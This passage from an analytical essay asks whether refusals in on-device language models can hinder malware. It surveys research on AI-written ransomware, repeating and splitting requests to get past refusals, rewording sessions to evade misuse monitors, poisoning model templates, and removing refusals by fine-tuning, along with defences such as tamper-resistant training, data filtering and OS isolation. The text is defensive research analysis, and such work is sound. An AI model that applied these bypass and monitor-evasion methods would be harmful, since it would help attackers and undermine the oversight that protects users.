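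The larger model also refused 12% of requests to destroy files on the industrial controller, 20% of requests for a ransom note on the personal computer, and 10% of requests for one on the controller. It complied in every case when the prototype automatically asked again. A program can repeat a request at almost no cost where a person might give up. Raz and colleagues estimated that a complete attack would cost about $0.70, even at the rates for GPT-5, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Counting only the model's first answers would make it look safer than it was.

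### The smaller model's mistakes

An attacker could avoid all these refusals by using the smaller model, but that model performed worse. It found 63% of the planted sensitive files, compared with 69% for the larger model, and its attacks reached 90% of the files it selected, compared with 96%. It also needed more attempts to get its code right.

The models differed most in encryption. Raz and colleagues asked for a specific, published encryption method and included an outline of it in the request. The larger model always implemented it correctly. The smaller model's code ran successfully in eight of the ten server runs but followed the method in only one of the eight. The other seven had small errors, such as putting bytes in the wrong order.

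These mistakes hinder the attacker more than they protect the victim, whose files are still unreadable. In most cases the attacker could adapt the decryption program to the error. But some errors would weaken the encryption, which might let the victim restore the files without paying. Others would make the files impossible to recover, which is the worst outcome for the victim and also hurts a criminal whose income depends on people believing that payment works.

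A real attacker could also avoid the problem more easily than the prototype could. Raz and colleagues had the model write the encryption code to test whether it could, but an attacker could simply include prewritten encryption code, as ordinary ransomware has done for decades.

### Do more capable models refuse more?

In the NYU experiment, the attacker had to choose between a capable model that sometimes refused and a compliant one that made mistakes. If this trade-off held generally, refusals would hinder even an attacker free to choose any model, because the more compliant models would produce worse results.

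Two models from one developer are not enough to establish that larger models refuse more often. A smaller Llama model refused more often than a larger one in Metere's tests and with one of the jailbreaks in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, so size is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse.

For some malicious code, an attacker may be able to use a highly capable model and still meet few effective refusals. *MalTool* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write malicious tools for AI agents, which are add-on programs that an agent can call while it works. The main experiments used three open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, with their safety training removed. The system was about as effective with the safety training left in place, and with leading hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

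The smaller NYU model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which a well-equipped personal computer can handle. The larger one takes up about 65 gigabytes and needs hardware that few people have at home. If malware had to use whatever model it found on a victim's computer, it would be more likely to find the smaller one, which never refused. This weakens the Oak Ridge argument, although some small models, such as the Gemma model in *LJ-Bench*, refuse much more often.

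### What the two cases say about the Oak Ridge argument

Each case reproduces part of the situation that Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge have in mind. In the Nx attack, the attacker had to use whichever models the victims had chosen, and the results were as erratic as Oesch and colleagues predict. But the refusals came from hosted models, whose providers can add filters and update them at any time. A downloaded model may refuse less often, so the share of Claude interactions that ended in refusal, a quarter, is not an estimate of how often a local model would refuse.

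In the NYU experiment, the refusals came from open-weight models running without a provider's filter, much like those on a victim's computer. But the researchers had chosen the models, knew how they behaved and could design the requests around them. An attacker who met an unfamiliar model might have got more refusals or less usable code. The experiment also used planted files and had no security software to stop the attack. The results show that such an attack can work, but they are little evidence of how often it would succeed.

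Both cases also date from August 2025, so the rates describe models of that time, but the way the refusals failed is less likely to become outdated. In each attack, the model refused a step that the attacker could do without. The Nx malware had already taken the tokens that gave access to victims' GitHub accounts, and the NYU prototype had already made the list of files it went on to encrypt. To stop either kind of attack, a model would have to refuse a step that the rest of the attack depends on, and keep refusing when the program repeats the request.

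## What if each request looks harmless?

A model can refuse only if something in the request shows that it is harmful, and many of the tasks an intruder wants done are routine, such as listing the files in a folder, summarising a document or making a program start when the computer does. The computer's owner could ask for the same things in the same words. Security researchers call tasks like these dual-use.

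A model with perfect refusal training would decline every openly harmful request, however worded, and answer every ordinary one. It would therefore still assist an attack made up entirely of ordinary requests. The Oak Ridge demonstration relied partly on ordinary requests for small programming tasks, and the NYU ransomware prompted a model for one step at a time.

### The request and its purpose

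Linder, Segal and colleagues argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductory wording. Both asked the model to collect likely password files from a company's cloud storage and then erase the logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

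Linder and colleagues would rather base the decision on the technical content. They rate a request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This works well for some requests. Almost no legitimate user wants to encrypt a Windows system folder, for example, so a model could refuse that request whatever reason the user gives.

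Refusal works less well for a startup task. The experts who rated the requests thought that a guide to running a script automatically at Windows login would do a meaningful part of an attacker's work, but they also rated the request low-risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rated a nearly identical request about a Cisco network device medium-risk and quite uncommon. These ratings are matters of judgement, but a policy that refused the Windows request would turn away many administrators.

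*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model gave a detailed answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by training GPT-5 to consider the safety of its answer instead of guessing at the user's intent. During training, each answer received a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore received no reward, however helpful it was, while a general answer that left out the dangerous details could still score well. In a controlled comparison, this training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left answers to openly malicious ones about as safe as before.

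The method suits requests where the danger lies in the detail, but a list of file names can't be made safer by making it vaguer. The harm depends on who receives the list, and, as Li and Zhao point out, a model has no information about what the person asking is authorised to do.

### Gemini Nano's work for an intruder

Gemini Nano's search for passwords and keys in source code is a dual-use task, since security teams run the same search on their own files to remove secrets before an intruder finds them. In their November 2026 experiments, Fleshman and Lucas scored the search against two kinds of innocent file.

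| Files without secrets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic decoys, such as placeholder passwords | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary library code | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged files that held a secret, and recall (*R*) is the share of files with secrets that the model flagged. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are. The second row is closer to what an intruder would find, since most files on a real computer contain nothing that resembles a password.

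Gemini Nano also detected personal data in emails from the energy company Enron, with an F1 of 0.92. That score is less certain, because the answers it was scored against came from another detection model. For more sensitive data, such as financial details and government identity numbers, the F1 was 0.74.

In the simulated theft, the model had to read a password from a picture of a note on a desk, use it to open an encrypted archive, look through five files and copy the one containing a private key into a collection folder. The explicit plan and checklist raised its success rate from 60% to 82% (41 of 50 trials) by making up for poor planning. Without them, the model carried out individual steps reliably but often failed to recognise the target when it found it.

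### What the missing refusals mean

Fleshman and Lucas did not measure or report refusals, but they explain all nine failures in the 50 trials with the explicit plan. In two, the model copied the wrong file, and in the other seven it misread the password at first and ran out of steps. Refusals therefore did not stop any of those 50 trials. The failures in the open-goal trials can't be counted by cause in this way, though Fleshman and Lucas attribute them to poor planning.

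The stated goal in the trials was to recover a key from an encrypted backup, which the computer's owner might well want to do. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how Gemini Nano would answer an openly malicious request, and they don't show that it never refuses.

The model also had little opportunity to decline, because the attacker's program restricted its replies to a fixed format in which it had to choose its next action from a list. In a separate test of 240 questions where the correct response was to take no action, Gemini Nano got 75% right and otherwise invented a plausible action. Those questions were not about safety, but the result suggests that a small model working in a fixed format may act when it should not. Testing openly harmful goals with and without the format would show how much the format affects refusals.

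### Google's "Won't Fix"

Google's decision to mark Fleshman's report "Won't Fix" concerned access to the model and did not settle how the model should behave. It fits Chrome's exclusion of attacks by code that already runs as the user. Google's rewards for reported flaws exclude the same attacks.

The policy is partly reasonable, since Gemini Nano helps an intruder find valuable files faster but gives them no new permissions. But Fleshman and Lucas argue that the exclusion makes Chrome more attractive to attackers, because weaknesses that researchers report may go unfixed. An organisation can disable the model through Chrome's enterprise policies.

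### Refusing the whole and answering the parts

None of the requests in the Gemini Nano trials needed to be disguised. Other researchers have tested what happens when an attacker takes a task that a model would refuse and splits it into innocent-looking parts.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, selected because weak models got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of them. A weak model then divided each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to GPT-5 and assembled an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, and this method got up to 50.6% of the original questions right. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, but the best of four conventional jailbreaks got only 18.7% right.

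Splitting the questions into parts helped most against the models that refused most often. It made little difference with OpenAI's o3-mini, which got 78% of the questions right when asked directly. GPT-5 left about half of the parts unanswered, so its refusals still hindered the attacker. However, the questions were about biology, and the parts of a malware attack may be easier or harder to disguise.

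In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested whether the way a harmful task is divided affects how often an attack succeeds. They gave nine hosted models two tasks, building a phishing kit (a fake login page with an email to lure the victim) and assembling an incendiary device. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half the components on a checklist. Across 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The share of failed attempts that were refusals fell in the same order.

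Models differed widely around these averages. Splitting the task did not meaningfully help the attacker against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the components for the incendiary device in any arrangement, while the smaller GPT-5 mini produced a working login form in 82% of the phishing runs. So a model can resist some split-up tasks, at least when the parts are unusual. Nobody has shown that a model can resist them when the parts are file searches and startup scripts without also refusing many legitimate users.

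### Judging the whole conversation

If the requests all arrive in one session, a model could consider them together, and there is some evidence that models do. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 75 real cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight hosted models. The models complied 74.2% of the time when asked directly, but 57.2% of the time when the researchers first worked through the task with them in stages and then asked for another version. Of the 105 answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 referred to something earlier in the conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that remained compliant.

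This seems to contradict Isak and Dressman, whose attacks succeeded more often over a conversation than in a single prompt. The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues kept the original question in the conversation, so the purpose was clear throughout, whereas Isak and Dressman gave each part an innocent explanation. The extra caution also reduced compliance with clearly benign requests, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200.

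Judging a request by the whole session also depends on having an accurate record of that session. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues inserted invented model replies before an ambiguous question. Compliance was 57.8% when the invented replies were refusals and 81.0% when they were acceptances. This matters for malware because the attacker's program may supply the conversation history as well as the request.

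Fleshman and Lucas kept one Gemini Nano session open for the whole operation, and the explicit plan set out every step at the start. The model therefore had much of the history needed to recognise the attack, but it still carried out the plan. Its session can hold only 9,216 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so in a longer attack it would no longer have access to the early steps.

An alternative is to use a monitor, a separate program that reads the conversation and raises an alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations in which a user split a harmful task into steps for an AI agent. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of harmful conversations while raising false alarms on no more than 10% of innocent ones.

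That false-alarm rate would make a monitor hard to use. If one conversation in a thousand were malicious, a monitor that caught 95% of the malicious ones would raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one. The main monitors also used models with 26 or 27 billion parameters, which few office computers could run alongside their normal work.

Pramod and colleagues also checked the timing of the alarms. They defined a harm window that runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the action that carries out the overall goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside this window in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation. An early alarm is much better for a victim than a late one, but it gives investigators little evidence, and the same preparation could be part of honest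 work.

Monitoring doesn't necessarily require such a large model. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen and Kumar, 2026) describes a detector from the company Highflame that keeps a running summary of the user's apparent intent across messages. It scored an F1 of 0.84 on multi-step jailbreaks, compared with 0.67 for two existing filters, and added less than 20 milliseconds of delay on a modest server graphics processor. However, jailbreaks usually lead to a request that the model should refuse, and a series of ordinary file operations may never include one.

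### When each request arrives in a fresh session

Malware can avoid all of this by starting a new session for every request. Unless the software running the model adds some form of memory, the model has no information about earlier requests, and better refusal training cannot provide it. Detection then requires a separate system that keeps records across sessions.

Isak and Dressman built one such system, Magnet, which keeps a list of what each user has obtained. Experts break each known attack into the components it requires. For each session *j*, a model reads the answers and records which components they contained as a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ. Magnet combines the rows as *V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ, so a component stays on the list once the user has obtained it, and repeated or irrelevant sessions don't change the list. When the list covers a large enough share of any attack's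 components, Magnet flags the user.

On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. Brown and colleagues also found that it helps to keep each user's most suspicious requests and review them together. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this raised the chance that their detector would rank a random harmful user above a random innocent one from 71% to 86%. With a smaller, specially trained model, the chance rose only from 76% to 79%. Attackers could weaken the detector by mixing in many innocent requests.

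In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested a more persistent attacker. A strong model reworded the suspicious sessions in 26 simulated attacks until each session looked authorised to a detector that read it alone, or until the model ran out of attempts. Azarafrooz compared that detector with one that read the full log and one that read a selection of up to 50 suspicious entries.

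| What the detector read | Attacks caught before rewording | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on innocent cases that resembled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of suspicious entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The perfect score in the first row is partly due to a detector that flagged cases too readily, including most of the difficult innocent ones. Reading everything did not solve the problem, because a few suspicious sessions were easy to miss among many that looked authorised. The selection did best on both counts, but with so few scenarios the exact figures could easily change.

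The rewording failed for 23 of the 113 sessions that the first detector had flagged, most often where the harmful content was plain in the text and no believable cover story existed. This supports the defenders' best reply to the dual-use problem, that some steps are hard to make look innocent. The larger NYU model's frequent refusals to write code that printed private files also support this.

An attacker can respond by leaving those incriminating steps to ordinary code and asking the model only questions that anyone might ask. In Fleshman and Lucas's simulation, the attacker's program supplied the tools for opening the archive and copying the key, and Gemini Nano chose which tools to use and what to use them on.

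### Who would keep the records?

All three cross-session systems rely on someone being able to link a user's requests. The provider of a hosted model can often do this through the user's account, although an attacker may spread the work over several accounts. Isak and Dressman did not test their system against this tactic, and it recognises only attacks that experts have described in advance.

Linking the requests is easier in one respect on a victim's computer, because they all come from the same machine. But they are mixed with the owner's own requests, which may dilute the evidence much as an attacker's decoys would. A larger problem is that there may be no records of the requests. Fleshman and Lucas recommend that browsers start telling organisations which sites use the model and how often. Such reports could reveal unexpected use, but a detector like Magnet would also need the model's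 answers.

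## Can refusals hold on a computer the attacker controls?

Malware can often change the model on a victim's computer, although Oesch and colleagues assume it can only send the model requests. Malware runs with the permissions of the person who opened it, and if that person installed the model, those permissions usually cover the model's settings and files. The value of a refusal depends on how much of this the attacker can change.

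| What the attacker can do | Example | What refusals still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Only send requests | Another account runs the model and protects its files | The model behaves as it did in testing, so its refusal rate is a fair guide |
| Change how the model is run | The attacker edits the model's standing instructions or turns off a filter | The training is intact, but test results may no longer apply |
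| Change or replace the model's files | The attacker swaps in an uncensored copy | Nothing reliable, though some training methods make refusals harder to remove |

Published refusal rates nearly always describe an unmodified model that an attacker can only send requests to. Such an attacker can still reword, split up or repeat a request, but the organisation can at least test the same model that the attacker will use.

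Software other than the model has to restrict an attacker to sending requests, and some of the most popular software does not. Ollama, for example, requires no login. According to *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), a program can use Ollama's interface to overwrite or delete the installed models and download others, as well as to send requests. Malware on a computer with a standard Ollama installation can therefore do everything in the table.

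### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training changes surprisingly little inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and in each model one pattern in those numbers largely determined whether it refused. Removing the pattern mostly stopped refusals, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests. The single pattern is a simplification, because later research has found refusals spread over several patterns and many layers of the network, especially in very large models.

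Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer begins, because a model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If those tokens form an apology, even a model with no safety training will most likely go on to refuse. But the training does little to make a model refuse once it has started to answer helpfully.

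An attacker who controls the software or the model files can change the model's internal activity directly, while one who can only send requests must influence it through words. The attacker with direct control needs to change very little, because the model already has the abilities that its refusals were holding back.

### Changing how the model is run

A local model needs a program to load and run its weights. That program adds standing instructions, assembles the text the model reads, picks each token from the model's predictions and may filter the result. An attacker who controls the program can change any of these steps without modifying the weights.

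Filters offer the least resistance. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider them worth releasing alongside an open-weight model, but note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

Changing how a model is run can also weaken its refusals. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that restricting a model's output to a set grammar raised the success rate of malicious-code requests by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models. They also found that extra safety training could reverse the effect. Developers can build such training into future models, but they have to discover each weakness first.

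### The NemoClaw flaw

In August 2026, Itach and Luz, researchers at Oasis Security, showed how an outsider could alter a local model without first getting malware onto the computer. The attack relied on a flaw in NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool that runs the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach. The agent's model can run outside the sandbox, on the same computer, through Ollama.

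NemoClaw made Ollama accept connections from other machines so that the agent could reach the model. This turned off one of the two checks that Ollama uses in place of a login, and a malicious web page could get past the other. A single visit to such a page gave the attacker full control of the model server. The installation message implied that only the user's computer could connect.

Itach and Luz used this access to add a sentence to the model's template. An agent sends a model several items, including its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The template determines how the server combines them into the single text that the model reads. After the change, the model received the added sentence in every conversation, whatever instructions the agent sent, while the model's name and size stayed the same.

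Ollama shows a model's template on request, so an owner who had kept a copy of the original could compare the two. Luz therefore slightly overstated the problem in telling SiliconANGLE, for *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". But few owners would think to check the template, and nothing would prompt the agent to.

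The demonstration planted a harmless marker, which then appeared in the agent's answers. Itach and Luz did not test whether a planted instruction would make the model stop refusing. It might, just as a false excuse sometimes works in an ordinary request, or the model might still refuse because of its training. But an attacker could do plenty of damage without overcoming a refusal. Itach and Luz suggest that an attacker could instruct the model never to raise security concerns, or to recommend software that the attacker controls. Safety training is unlikely to make a model reject such instructions, because they resemble the preferences that legitimate developers set.

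The flaw received a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and no real attacks had been reported when Oasis disclosed it, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. An outside expert told SiliconANGLE that NemoClaw's current design rejects the exposed arrangement in the set-ups it covers. That keeps web pages out, but malware already running on the computer doesn't need to go through a web page.

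### Changing or replacing the files

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to their work, and others use it to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have had their safeguards disabled this way. An attacker who can write to a victim's model folder has little reason to train a model there, since they can replace the victim's model with a copy altered beforehand.

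OpenAI studied the problem before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not test only the version they release, because a determined attacker will modify it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as that attacker would. Further training reduced its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities.

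OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. It trained the model on 264 problems from public hacking competitions, then tested it on harder problems and on five simulated computer networks. The model's score on professional-level problems rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored level with or below o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. None of the models succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

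The study is good evidence that a capable attacker who has the model's files can remove its refusals. It also shows that removing them does not always help the attacker. The original gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tests, so there were none to remove. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early.

But competition problems are recognised exercises, so a model may refuse them less often than requests for real malware. In the NYU ransomware experiment, the same model refused most requests for code to print a victim's private files. An attacker who removed those refusals would have had the more capable of the two models tested, without its main drawback.

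The study's reassuring result is also becoming out of date, because lack of ability will protect victims less as models improve. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that even small open models may reach the high-risk level if progress continues.

### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

Several research groups have tried to build models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks do less damage. Other methods disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, or train the model while interfering with it.

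Developers of these methods often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, but independent testers get much lower figures. Casper and colleagues report that the best result to hold up in outside tests is resistance to several hundred training steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

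Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with built-in defences, using nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the most effective settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer answer well is of little use to a criminal.

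All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74, and an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.88. Smaller experiments with 32- and 70-billion-parameter models gave similar results, so larger size offered no protection.

TAR lowered the Llama model's worst-case score by 0.12, but it also made the model so much less capable that few people would choose to install it. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

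The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a method called Booster cut the score for one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was largely ineffective against the full-strength attack.

Partial protection may still be worth having, because refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the model's refusals. It should test the fine-tuned version, since the original's refusal rate may no longer apply.

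### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. If this works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little, because the model still cannot provide that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with relevant documents filtered out. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In some versions, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

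The filtered models knew much less about the target subject but performed as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the target subject, which is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing post-training methods could resist.

In absolute terms, this is still a modest obstacle. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training material to hinder attackers more. The dataset they used belongs to a collection of data and tests that cost its creators more than $200,000. Training material for hacking would be easier to find, since OpenAI was able to take its training problems from public competitions.

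O'Brien and colleagues found a more serious weakness in the filtered models, which could easily answer a question when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Weaker filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much text from several biology datasets as it had used for o4-mini, a comparable model, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests.

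In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to strengthen filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They measured resistance by how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

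| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because defences often get weaker as models get larger. Other abilities declined only slightly, though performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, dropped somewhat.

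The ratio of 20 sounds better than the two million tokens behind it. That is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the largest model. These figures also look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers. Those predictions may improve as soon as the model picks up the papers' style.

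### Would filtering work for malware?

Filtering training data works best on specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, from tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents doesn't prevent a tendency because a model can show it without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

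Sources disagree about how well filtering training data would work for hacking knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changing training data as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, including of cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that dual-use material is hard to filter, but still considers filtering safer than relying on current post-training safeguards. It suggests that developers could train the dual-use material back in for approved purposes, at a cost that would be reasonable for them but high for an attacker.

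The sceptics have the better case about the malware in this debate. A developer might be able to filter out instructions for exploiting particular software flaws, but an intruder who is already inside a computer may not need them. The NYU ransomware and the Oak Ridge demonstration both relied on ordinary programming tasks, such as listing and deleting files. A model that had never learned to do these things would be useless to programmers. Malware can also supply specialist knowledge the model lacks, as the NYU ransomware did when it included an outline of the encryption method in its request.

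Filtering makes more sense for a model that was never meant to write code, such as Apple's built-in model, which has about 3 billion parameters. In its developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), Apple explains that it did not optimise the model for code and advises against using it for that. This probably makes the model a poor choice for malware that needs to generate scripts, although Apple presents it as a limitation and not as a safeguard. The limitation would not stop malware that uses the model to sort documents. Apple recommends the model for summarising, classifying and tagging text, and Gemini Nano needed much the same skills to find passwords in the experiments by Fleshman and Lucas.

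### Could the operating system protect the model?

If no training method makes a model safe once an attacker has its files, the alternative is to keep the attacker from accessing them. An operating system could run the model as a separate service under its own account. Ordinary programs could send it requests and receive answers but could not access the weights, the template, the standing instructions or the filters. The service could also check a digital signature before loading the model, so that an altered file would not run.

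This would restrict ordinary malware to sending requests, as the Oak Ridge argument requires. Microsoft counts the separation between Windows users as a security boundary, so a way for one user's program to tamper with a model protected by another account could qualify as a flaw to fix. The boundary would protect the model's files and settings. Refusals would still be a learned tendency, and persuading the model to answer would not violate the boundary.

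An intruder who gained administrator rights could still change everything. Hardware locking, which Casper and colleagues discuss, could in principle give stronger protection by tying a model to particular secure chips and certifying that it may run there. They consider it mainly as a way to control how a new model spreads, and think the need for specialised hardware would limit it to niche uses.

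Apple's built-in model shares some features with an isolated service. It is part of the operating system, and apps use it through a framework that Apple supplies. Filters trained by Apple, which it calls guardrails, check both the model's input and its output. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers when someone has worded a request to get past the input check. Most downloaded models lack such filters.

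Apple designed its advice for honest developers with unpredictable users. It trained the model to give an app's instructions priority over the user's requests, and it tells developers never to put untrusted text in the instructions. When the app is malware, its author writes both the instructions and the requests, so the priority rule offers no protection. The guardrails still apply, but they screen for harmful content, which a list of someone's tax documents doesn't contain.

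Apps may also have some control over the guardrails. According to a reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, developers can turn them off in some cases, though the model may still refuse. According to another, the guardrails vary with the device's language and region settings, so two victims with the same model may have different protection.

The security company CyCraft tested the model's training and the guardrails together. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports that they blocked most attacks, but that a few answers might have been useful to an attacker. This is better evidence for layered safeguards than for refusals alone, and the requests tested were recognisably harmful.

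Google and Microsoft promise less protection when the attacker controls the computer. Google does not consider it a flaw when a program on the user's computer accesses Gemini Nano. Microsoft's list of security boundaries includes none specific to language models, so a built-in model gets only the protection of the account or process it runs in.

Isolation would help most on computers where the built-in model is the only one an intruder can conveniently use, but it cannot stop the intruder from using a different model.

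## What if the attacker uses a different model?

When the victim's model refuses a request, malware can substitute another model or do the task without one. The refusal therefore hinders the attacker only if those alternatives are worse.

Suppose that getting an answer from the victim's model has difficulty *V*, and the easiest alternative has difficulty *S*, where both include expense and the risk of getting caught. A sensible attacker takes the easier option, so the difficulty they face is min(*V*, *S*). Firmer refusals raise *V*, but once *V* exceeds *S* the attacker switches to the alternative, and raising *V* further has no effect. At best, a model that refused every request from malware would be as safe as having no local model at all, the first of the four Oak Ridge tiers. Anything that makes the alternatives harder to use raises this limit, so refusals are worth more on a computer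 where an attacker has trouble using anything else.

| Alternative | What the attacker needs | What can expose or stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Someone to write it in advance | Antivirus software that recognises the code or its behaviour |
| Hosted model | An internet connection and usually an account or key | The provider, which can see the requests and cancel the key; the victim's network logs |
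| Open-weight model installed on a captured machine | A powerful enough machine and a download of many gigabytes | The download, the disk space and the load on the processor |
| Small model carried inside the malware | Enough memory and processing power on each victim's computer | The size of the file and the load on the computer |

### Ordinary code

Most malware has never needed a model, and some malware that uses one could work without it. Volta-Autodoxer is a Windows infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable data. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a mature stealer with an optional AI layer. Its ordinary code takes saved passwords, login sessions, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. It gathers facts about the victim, such as home address and employer, and searches the victim's email for receipts that confirm the address. It sends a summary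 to a hosted model only after that, and the model writes a report ranking what the attacker could most profitably exploit.

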